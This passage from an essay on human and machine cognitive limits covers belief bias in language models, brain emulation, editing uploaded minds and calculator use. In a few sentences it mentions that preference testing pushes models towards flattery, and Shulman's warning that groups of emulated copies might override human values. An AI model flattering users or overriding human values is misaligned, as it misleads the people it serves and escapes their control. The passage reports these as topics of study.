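Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They calculated the difference between a model's average internal activity for arguments it called valid and for those it called invalid. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction the same way, using statements the model called true or false. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the two scored between 0.53 and 0.64, while directions for other yes-or-no distinctions scored close to zero. Adding the "true" direction to a model's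 activity could change its verdict from invalid to valid. Models in which the two directions were more alike had a stronger bias.

So these models seem to use much the same internal signal for "this is true" and "this follows". That explains how the bias works but not where it came from.

### Which stage of training produces the bias

A language model learns to predict a huge amount of text in pretraining, then learns from a much smaller set of instructions and good responses in fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of these stages by taking two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuning each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They did this three times with different random settings, which gave twelve models, and measured 32 biases in each.

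Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining than from fine-tuning. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 on a measure of how well items fit their groups, which runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

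A score of 0.104 still means fairly loose groups. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that human writing is the source. Some results also count against simple inheritance, because if human text passed on the human bias, both models should have leaned the same way. On one test of belief bias, both scored close to zero before fine-tuning. With their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, where a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction from people's.

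### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning models are trained further by having them write long chains of thought and rewarding them when the final answer is correct. This reward doesn't depend on what a person would have said, so it should weaken errors learned from human text, at least on problems with a known answer.

Training language models to reason seems to make their choices between gambles less like people's. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 language models and 360 people with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the highest average payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the agent's at 0.86 or higher, and those of ordinary conversational models at less than 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the study used gambles on which people are known to depart from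 the highest average payoff. Reasoning models also gave consistent answers whether the options appeared as gains or as losses. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

The conversational models were more sensitive to gains and losses than people, which is hard to explain as imitation. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) found something similar in a game where players pay to uncover prizes and then choose a basket. When the game suggested a random basket before the first choice, people took it 35 percent of the time, while GPT-5 took it 64 percent of the time with minimal reasoning and 60 percent with low reasoning. More reasoning brought the strongest models down to about the human level, but it cost more.

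*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 management scenarios, each with a version designed to trigger one of six biases. Across 12,350 answers, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, and reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. The models clearly showed the human bias only for anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Four of the other biases leaned the opposite way in every model, but with five scenarios for each bias, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Asking a model to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but this could be chance.

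The studies tested different kinds of problem, which may explain the disagreement. A model can use written steps to calculate a gamble's average payoff or apply the rules of a syllogism. Deciding how much of a budget to spend on a project has no such method, so a longer chain of thought may not correct the first impression. Kraishan's test of long reasoning was also weaker for some models, since GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever its limit.

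Results on tasks with definite answers mostly fit this explanation. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a belief when new evidence contradicts it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in one of the models, Qwen3-32B. But reasoning steps help only if they work out whether the conclusion follows. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that appear to analyse an invalid argument in their chains of thought, then accept it because the conclusion is true.

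### Errors that people would not make

Tests designed for people are good at finding weaknesses that models share with people and bad at finding any others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, therefore started from the task that shapes a language model. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A system's strengths and weaknesses depend on the problem that shaped it.
2. The main problem that shaped language models is predicting the next word of internet text.
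3. Models should therefore be more accurate when the task is common in such text, and when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and likelihood should not matter.

They compare the resulting errors to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. Tests of GPT-4 supported the predictions.

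| Task | Likely version | Unlikely version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely one |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is an unlikely one |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual rules | 23% for a rare variant |

The model could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29 it also answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text.

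A good text predictor might answer with a common number even when its own count points to a rarer one. Suppose, for illustration, that the network's count makes 29 twice as likely as 30, but 30 is five times as common in text. Combining the two gives odds of five to two in favour of 30. Leaning towards the common answer when the evidence is uncertain is the right policy for predicting text, although it is wrong for counting.

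The cipher errors look particularly unlike human ones. One message, with every letter shifted 12 places along the alphabet, was a remark that something had not been planned from the start. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who slipped while decoding letter by letter would have misspelled a few words, not written a fluent sentence about something else.

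Part of this evidence has a more ordinary explanation. People also do worse at tasks they have rarely practised, so a model's trouble with an unusual formula might be much like a pupil's trouble with 7 × 8. The effect of the answer's likelihood is harder to explain this way, because the rule stays the same and only the sentence changes. The case is also stronger because McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training task before running the tests, whereas evolutionary explanations of human weaknesses usually come after the weakness is known.

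A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, often matching its own performance on common ones. A gap reappeared when the group made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. On the cipher, accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. Given the argument, one would expect this pattern from a model that learned first from text and then from rewards for correct answers.

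### Animals and "ghosts"

Karpathy considers the different pressures that shaped animal minds and language models more important than their differences in substrate and learning method. Animals evolved in a dangerous and social world, which gave them drives for self-preservation and status, emotions such as fear that work as built-in rules for survival, and brains that spend much of their effort on understanding others. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Training on problems then encourages them to guess what will earn a reward, and companies' tests of which version users prefer encourage flattery.

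The account is also meant to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at any one task may die, so evolution favours general competence, whereas nothing comparable happens to a model that miscounts the letters in a word. But evolution favours competence only at tasks that animals face, which do not include long multiplication. Human abilities may look general partly because people usually judge them by tasks that people can do.

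Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" because they arise from imitating people's documents, and describes pretraining as a "crappy" version of evolution that provides a starting point for further learning. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution passes on very little knowledge. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it must mostly supply a way of learning. Karpathy replied that pretraining supplies both knowledge and general methods of solving problems, and that models might be better with less of the knowledge. The two may be hard to separate, since in the models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, knowledge of what is true was mixed up with the judgment of what logically follows.

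### The order of difficulty

People learn to add long before they can learn research mathematics, and most never learn the latter. Language models seem to have reversed this order. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Yet models that researchers tested earlier that year still got many long sums wrong. This looks like an example within mathematics of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

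The two results come from very different conditions, though. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In most of the tests of long sums, the model had one attempt and no checker. If a model wrote one faulty line in every million, the chance of 17 million lines without a fault would be about one in 24 million. With a checker, the model could find the seventeen or so faulty lines and rewrite them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes current AI models as "fuzzy and statistical" and the proof-checker as completely literal.

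Written steps also matter, since most of the errors in long sums came from models that had to answer at once or with little thinking. The models also differed. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not identify the version of Claude, and that Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising approach. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had described an unreleased version that tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although it improved a known result on a related problem.

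People show the same reversal to some extent, since a mathematician with paper, a computer and several months might prove a theorem and still be unable to add two 50-digit numbers mentally. But a person has to become reliable at simple sums before going on, because schools teach mathematics in stages and each stage uses the one before, whereas a language model is trained on sums and proofs together. Text also helps much less with long sums, because a random 50-digit number follows no pattern that could be learned.

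The proof also shows that learning by imitation does not limit a model to what people have already done. Claude had no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. It started with what it had learned from predicting human text, and went further with the help of more training, written reasoning, a proof-checker and a mathematician's guidance.

Small problems that are hard for people are largely hard for models too. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study that gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem and compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, and arithmetic was the least demanding kind for both. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) found more detailed similarities. Its models generally wrote more when a sum had more numbers, more digits or a carry.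 A carry significantly slowed people on problems written in numerals but not on those written in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same difference.

Critics of this research point out that models and people can find the same problems hard without solving them the same way. A longer sum requires more steps, whoever does it, so the likeness may come from the problems themselves and not from human text. Hu and Wang describe a related experiment that supports this. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's written reasoning, the copies produced text of the same form, but the correlation between its length and people's response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The closer match had come from training that rewarded correct answers.

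## Whether an uploaded mind would keep its human limits

A language model learns from what people write, whereas an uploaded mind would be a copy of a person's brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation because it reproduces the person's outputs by whatever means work. An emulation has to produce the same outputs through the same internal causes. If asked for 47 × 38, the diary model would calculate as language models do and make their kinds of mistake, while an emulation would calculate as the person does, including any mistakes the person would make.

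### Scanning, translating and simulating

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how engineers might make such a copy:

1. **Scan.** A laboratory preserves a brain chemically, cuts it into extremely thin slices and photographs them through electron microscopes, which destroys the brain. Experts at a workshop in Oxford thought the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
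2. **Translate.** Software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses, and estimates how every cell and synapse behaves.
3. **Simulate.** A computer updates the state of all the simulated cells from moment to moment and exchanges signals with a simulated or robotic body.

These steps require engineers to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect, and how each part responds to its neighbours. If they get that right, thinking should follow, even if nobody understands how the brain thinks.

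Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish degrees of success. One kind of emulation would behave and learn like a human being, though not like anyone in particular. A more demanding kind would keep most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain was scanned, so unlike the first, it would already know the multiplication table when it was started.

### How far the work has got

The largest whole brain mapped so far is a fruit fly's. An international group published the wiring of all 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons.

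For larger animals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

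A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working copy would need. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it shows how many synapses join each pair of neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. A well-known fly model from 2024 filled these gaps by giving every neuron the same properties and setting the strength of each connection to its synapse count multiplied by a single constant. Despite these simplifications, models of this kind have predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming.

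The method suits flies because their brains are very similar to one another and the wiring determines much of what they do. Learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Somebody who learns that 7 × 8 is 56 probably stores the fact largely in the strengths of existing synapses, and the simple fly model uses guesses for those strengths. A human copy made the same way might see and move passably but not know what 7 × 8 is.

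In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted millions of views with a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. Some people took the fly to be the first uploaded animal. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it "still very much a work-in-progress". Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* notes that the original scan covered only the brain, so the company could not trace the real motor neurons and instead linked brain signals to ready-made movement patterns. The model's synapses also never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. A critical essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the ring of activity that a real fly uses to track its heading. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of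 success. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years.

Researchers have simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state, so it was not doing any task that a mouse does. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

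The term "digital twin" causes further confusion. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that a Stanford project to build one will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such a model resembles the one trained on a diary, but with far richer data.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives a similar estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. A 2023 study put the cost of checking a map of the mouse brain by hand at 7 to 21 billion dollars. Schons thinks that new methods, including AI that corrects its own tracing, could produce the whole map for 100 million dollars in about five years. Better AI could bring these dates forward, as Sandberg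 and Bostrom suggested in 2008.

### The argument for inheritance

A short argument supports the suggestion, made in the comments on *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, that an uploaded human being might be bad at mathematics:

1. A faithful copy of a brain preserves the organisation that produces the person's behaviour.
2. In most people, that organisation produces poor arithmetic.
3. So a faithful copy of most people would be poor at arithmetic, whatever computer ran it.

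The first premise is nearly true by definition, because a copy that behaved differently would not count as faithful. It is less clear how much detail a copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer depends on whether the brain has what they call scale separation, meaning a level below which the details don't affect behaviour. Computers have such a level. Someone can reproduce a computer's behaviour by copying only the 1s and 0s, because small variations in the chips' electric currents make no difference to the logic. If the brain has one too, engineers can copy it at that level, but otherwise they probably can't emulate it at all. Most of the workshop's experts guessed that the level lies somewhere between the electrical pulses of single neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved 17 years later.

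An upload that left out too much of the brain's detail would be unlikely to do arithmetic better than the original person. A copy with slightly wrong synapses might forget some of the multiplication table or mix up more of it, but there is no reason to expect it to gain an adding circuit that the original brain lacked.

The comparison with emulated computers fails here. When a modern machine emulates an old one, it can recognise the old machine's instruction to multiply and pass the two numbers to its own processor, which returns the same answer much faster, without imitating every step of the calculation. A brain consists of cells that exchange pulses. It contains no instruction to multiply, and nobody can point to the place where 47 and 38 go in and 1786 should come out.

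### Whether the noise must be copied too

A brain can give different answers to the same question because its cells are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that no copy would follow exactly the same path as the original, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until they matter. They require only that the copy behave as the original might have with the same noise. A random number generator could supply that noise, unless the brain's own randomness carries hidden information, and they know of no evidence that it does. The copy would then make about as many arithmetic mistakes as the original, though on different sums.

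Engineers could also turn the generator down, which might remove some mistakes. Suppose 56 is on average a person's strongest memory for 7 × 8, but noise puts 48 ahead 13 percent of the time. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, halving it would reduce the errors to about 1 percent.

But reducing noise has the opposite effect on someone who has learned the wrong answer. In that person 48 is stronger on average, so less noise makes the mistake more likely. Some apparent noise may also come from what the person was thinking about a moment earlier, and a faithful copy has to preserve that. Noise even helps some sense organs detect faint signals. Reducing it is therefore worth trying as an experiment, but it might not improve the uploaded mind's arithmetic.

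### Whose arithmetic, and after how much practice

Whether the second premise holds depends on whose brain the engineers scan. A copy of Aaryan Shukla would be excellent at calculation from the start, unlike a copy of the student who preferred 47 to 36 as the answer to 9 × 4.

A copy could also practise, if the simulation included the changes in synapses through which brains learn. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a brain could complete ten years of practice at five hours a day, or about 18,000 hours, in 18 hours. Engineers could then duplicate the trained copy as often as they liked. But it would only become as good as a very good human calculator, and even the best of those make mistakes.

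The conclusion that the choice of computer makes no difference seems right for accuracy. A faster machine shortens every step by the same factor, so by the copy's own clock, a simulated neuron would still take as long to fire and recover as a living one, and its signals would be just as imprecise.

An uploaded mind would therefore not be a decisive test of the substrate explanation. If a copy running on silicon were bad at multiplication, researchers would know that living tissue itself was not the cause. But a defender of the explanation could reply that the program had also copied the slowness and imprecision of neurons. To test that reply, researchers would have to change the simulated neurons without changing their wiring, for example by letting them recover faster after firing, and see whether the copy's arithmetic improved.

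### Which limits end and which remain

Uploading affects different human limits in different ways.

| Limit | In a faithful copy | What could change it further |
|---|---|---|
| Slow thinking | Ends, given a fast enough computer | More computing power |
| A single body | Ends, since many copies can run at once | More computing power |
| Fatigue | Returns, but operators can restore a rested state | Editing the simulated chemistry |
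| Lifespan | No death from bodily causes, but perhaps mental ageing | Unknown |
| Learned methods | Remain at first | Practice |
| Interference | Remains | Editing how memories share neurons |
| Working-memory capacity | Remains | Editing how the brain holds items |

How much fatigue would limit an uploaded mind depends largely on its operators. A good emulation of a brain would reproduce tiredness, because tiredness affects behaviour. Operators could save the copy's state each morning and restore it whenever its concentration failed, but the copy would forget everything it had done since the save. This would hardly matter for a single multiplication, since somebody could write down the answer first, but a copy learning a new method would lose what it had learned.

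Sandberg and Bostrom think the scan might lose the contents of working memory, because the brain may hold them only as patterns of activity that stop when the brain does. The copy would then wake up with no memory of the last moments before the scan. But the capacity of working memory depends on how the brain is built, so someone who could hold four items before the scan should be able to hold four afterwards.

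Even the speed advantage has physical limits. A signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross a brain along its fastest fibres. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that computers sharing one emulation must be within that distance of each other to avoid longer delays. For a copy running 1,000 times faster, the limit is 300 metres.

### Speed in place of accuracy

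Suppose a person takes five minutes to multiply two large numbers without paper and gets the answer right 90 percent of the time. A copy running 1,000 times faster takes 0.3 seconds and is also right 90 percent of the time. It can use the time it saves to repeat the calculation. If it makes three attempts and accepts any answer that comes up at least twice, it succeeds when all three are right or exactly two are:

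0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Three attempts take less than a second and raise the reliability to 97.2 percent, while nine take 2.7 seconds and raise it to 99.9 percent. Repeating the attempts applies to a whole mind the same redundancy that would protect an adder made of unreliable neurons.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may be far from true. Three copies that start from the same saved state, with the same random numbers and the same question, will make the same mistake. Different random numbers help only with mistakes caused by noise. If the person has learned a wrong fact or a faulty way of carrying digits, every copy will have learned it too.

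The table shows how much this matters. In the middle column, 4 percent of problems involve something the person has learned wrongly, so every attempt at them fails. Attempts at the other problems are independent and succeed 93.75 percent of the time, so the overall reliability of a single attempt stays at 90 percent.

| Attempts | All errors independent | 4% of problems always fail | Identical copies |
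|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 96.0% | 90% |

When attempts share errors, adding more soon stops helping, and the middle column cannot rise above 96 percent however many are made. Two failed attempts could also give the same wrong answer even if noise caused both, because people's wrong products tend to come from the same few neighbouring entries in the multiplication table.

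Copies of an uploaded mind should catch more errors by using different methods than by repeating the same one. One copy could work out 47 × 38 digit by digit and another as 47 × 40 minus 94, since a weakness in one method need not affect the other. Copies of different people would also share fewer misconceptions than copies of one person.

The factor of 1,000 is itself an assumption. Eon's Michael Andregg, quoted in Cuarto Poder, argues that digital minds could be much faster than brains because transistors work billions of times faster than neurons. But a computer needs many operations to imitate one neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one second of a mouse neuron's activity takes between 0.3 and 4 million. The simulated mouse cortex needed up to 32 seconds of computing for one second of activity, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.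 To run 1,000 times faster than a living brain, that simulation would have to become up to 32,000 times faster, and a human brain has thousands of times as many neurons as the mouse cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that early emulations might well be slower than people.

### Hanson, Sotala and Shulman

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), forecasts a society of uploaded minds that remain close to human. He assumes that engineers will learn to copy brains well before they understand them, so they will be able to make only a few simple adjustments. He expects the large changes to come from running copies faster, making many of them, and choosing the most productive people to copy. An employer who wanted better mental arithmetic, for example, would copy someone who was better at it. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so a copy would eventually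 have to retire even though the computer running it had not worn out.

Kaj Sotala sees more room for change in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which considers what a mind could gain from being software. Besides extra processing power and the ability to make copies, Sotala discusses self-modification, including new mental modules for kinds of information that human brains did not evolve to handle. A module that adds numbers exactly would be a modest example. But the paper also covers artificial intelligences, which don't start from the same position as uploads. An upload can run faster and be copied as soon as it is on suitable hardware, but it can benefit from a new module only if someone knows how to connect the module to the rest of a human brain.

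Anyone who uses nine copies of an uploaded mind to check a sum has to decide what happens to the other eight afterwards, and most people would probably object to being deleted. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members accept such sacrifices for a shared purpose, and warns that these groups might override human values. If Shulman is right, the group's accuracy may matter more than that of each member. The group could be far more reliable than any of its members, although each of them would still confuse 7 × 8 with 6 × 8.

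Hanson and Sotala disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both would expect a copy to calculate like the original on its first day. Their forecasts differ mainly because Hanson expects people to copy brains long before they usefully understand them, while Sotala considers what that understanding would make possible.

### Editing a brain that nobody understands

The main objection to editing an uploaded mind is that engineers may not know what to change. Uploading is attractive because it might let them copy a brain without understanding it, but they may then have a complete list of its parts and no idea which ones to edit. The parts also have many uses. The connections that let 6 × 7 activate the answer to 6 × 8 may belong to a system that recalls useful memories in every other area of life, so weakening them might improve the mind's arithmetic but worsen its memory for faces.

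A larger network can hold more items in working memory, and a computer has room for extra simulated cells. But the new cells would need useful connections to the rest of the brain, which has spent decades learning to use the cells it has. Without those connections they would store nothing, and bad connections could cause more interference.

A supporter of editing can answer that software allows trial and error. Engineers could save the original, change one copy, test it, and discard the change if it did harm. At 0.3 seconds each, 200 multiplications would take a minute, and engineers could see whether the error rate had fallen from 10 percent to almost nothing. A copy running at that speed would also live through a year in less than nine hours, so slow effects on mood or judgment would have time to appear.

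Testing edits on a copy and restoring a backup if they fail works well when harm is easy to recognise. It is less reliable for changes that no one thinks to test for. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a demanding check in which people who know the original person try to tell the copy from the original, but friends would notice a change of temper sooner than a slight loss of imagination. The edited copy might not notice the loss either, since it would judge the edit with the edited brain. And if an emulation has experiences, restoring the backup doesn't undo what the discarded copy went through.

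The safest early edits would probably imitate changes that living brains already undergo. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated drugs, whose effects doctors would partly know from patients. But no known drug gives an ordinary person exact arithmetic, and to make a change that large, researchers would need to know in detail how the brain multiplies. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that anyone who understood the brain that well could probably build an artificial intelligence, and would then have less reason to copy a brain.

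## Removing a limit by design

An engineer who builds a mind from scratch has more freedom than one who edits a copied brain. If the new mind calculates badly, the engineer can connect it to a calculator. One commenter on *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* assumed that most artificial minds would come with a mathematical coprocessor, a chip built for calculation. People have calculators too, so this would give artificial minds little advantage in arithmetic, but designers could also add abilities much less like a calculator.

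### Faculties that people lack

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that a mind could have faculties that no human has. The main example is a sense for program code. Vision turns patterns of light into objects that people recognise without effort, but programmers have no similar sense for code and must reason their way through it. Yudkowsky compares a programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time, and blames the missing sense for how easily programs break.

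Sotala compares such a sense, a "codic cortex", to colour vision. The visual system picks out what stays the same, so a blue object looks blue in both yellow and red light. A codic cortex would likewise have to recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing. For example, one program might compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, by working upwards from the start, while another might repeatedly split the problem into two smaller ones. A programmer has to think to see that both produce the same numbers.

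Yudkowsky expects designers to build faculties that evolution could not, because engineers routinely plan changes that help only in combination, and evolution cannot make such changes. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter words to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A spare word could stand for a new amino acid, but changing its meaning would damage nearly everything that already used it, unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

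The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Uploaded minds would share some of the software advantages, including easy editing, copying, and cooperation between copies. Digital minds could also exchange memories as files, so a billion copies could all know what any one of them learned in the past hour. This requires a common format, which Bostrom doubts the first uploaded minds would have. Finally, designers could add new faculties, such as modules for engineering, programming and business strategy.

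The argument for new modules rests on the same point as Moravec's paradox, that seeing feels easy because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A mind with similar machinery for engineering might find engineering just as easy.

These arguments concern what is possible, and Yudkowsky warned that an artificial mind running on a computer would not necessarily have the strengths of ordinary programs. Language models, which make mistakes in arithmetic, have confirmed this. They have also become very skilled with code, as the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof show, although nobody designed a sense for it. Training may have produced something like a codic cortex. Researchers could look for one by checking whether a model's internal activity is nearly the same for the two Fibonacci programs.

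### A person with a calculator

Suppose a person and a language model each use a calculator to multiply two eight-digit numbers. A fast typist who presses ten keys a second needs about four seconds to enter the problem and copy out the answer, a quarter of the time Aaryan Shukla needs without a calculator. A model that writes 100 tokens a second and uses 20 for the exchange takes a fifth of a second. The difference matters most when each calculation depends on a judgment about the one before. A thousand such calculations would take the person more than an hour and the model just over three minutes, not counting the time for the judgments. The difference hardly matters for a single multiplication, and for a million similar ones both would write a program.

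Arithmetic needs little bandwidth (the amount of information a connection carries per second), since two eight-digit numbers contain only about 53 bits. A sense for code would need far more. A large program has millions of characters, and the useful result is a grasp of how the parts fit together, which nobody can read off a small display. Sotala cites the software engineer Fred Brooks, who noted that any picture of a program shows only a small part of it. The reply that people can use the same tools is therefore much weaker for a sense for code than for arithmetic.

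Calculators are reliable, but their users make mistakes when they enter and copy numbers. Someone who got one digit in 200 wrong would spoil about 15 percent of the eight-digit problems, which involve 32 digits each. Models can make the same mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied the result of its own program. People can avoid most of these errors by copying and pasting, and models could do the same with software that reads the numbers directly from the question.

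Users also have to know when to calculate and when to distrust the result. Someone who types 47 × 83 instead of 47 × 38 gets 3901, and can spot the mistake by making a rough estimate of 2000. The estimate wouldn't help if they had typed 47 × 39, because the result, 1833, is also close to 2000. The student who preferred 47 to 36 as the answer to 9 × 4 might miss both mistakes. A machine has no natural advantage here, and it may need a lot of training to use its calculator well.

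### Whether a calculator can be part of a mind

If an AI's calculator counts as part of the AI, a person's calculator may count as part of the person. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

"The Extended Mind", a paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, discusses the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about a second. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. In another example, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers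 argue that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs, because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, and trusts what he finds there.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first is that processing can take place outside the brain, for example in a calculator that its owner always carries and regularly uses. The second, which Gertler considers more contentious, is that beliefs can be outside the brain. The case of arithmetic depends only on the first claim.

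Critics object that the comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who thinks minds end at the skull could answer that moving a calculator into the head would not turn its operations into thinking. We could choose between the two views only if we already knew whether a mind can extend beyond the brain.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions still suggest a useful test of a design. A calculator that a model can use only in some conversations, and sometimes ignores, is less a part of the model than a phone is of someone who constantly uses it. But whether the calculator counts as part of the model affects only which of them we credit with a correct sum. Engineers can leave that question open and look for the errors that remain.

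### Calling a program

A language model with an outside calculator might deal with 34957 + 70764 as follows:

1. The model recognises that the question needs a sum and writes a line of code for it.
2. Software around the model interrupts it and runs the code on the processor.
3. The software adds the result, 105721, to the model's input.
4. The model resumes and copies the result into its answer.

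The addition is exact for numbers of any practical length, but the model depends on the surrounding software and has to stop for every call. It can still choose the wrong calculation or miscopy the result.

*IGC* (2025) puts the calculator inside the model instead. Its module converts digits into ordinary numbers, performs all four basic operations at once, takes a weighted average of the results, and converts that average back into digits. If addition gets all the weight, the output is the sum. The paper's version handles up to ten digits, which was all its benchmark required. The network still has to supply the right numbers and weights.

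### Writing out steps that someone can check

Writing out the steps already makes models very accurate at arithmetic. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All their mistakes were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its correct ones, so they would have given a user no warning.

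Mohsenvand's system got all 220 problems right using a model with 0.8 billion weights. By itself, the model got at most 23 right. In the system, an ordinary program lays out the problem on a sheet and shows the model a picture of three cells. For addition, the cells contain the two digits of a column and the carry. The model outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation, and the program writes them down and moves to the next column. For 34957 + 70764, the program first shows the model 7, 4 and no carry, and the model outputs the digit 1 and a carry of 1. Because the carry is written on the sheet, the model cannot forget it as Turing's player did.

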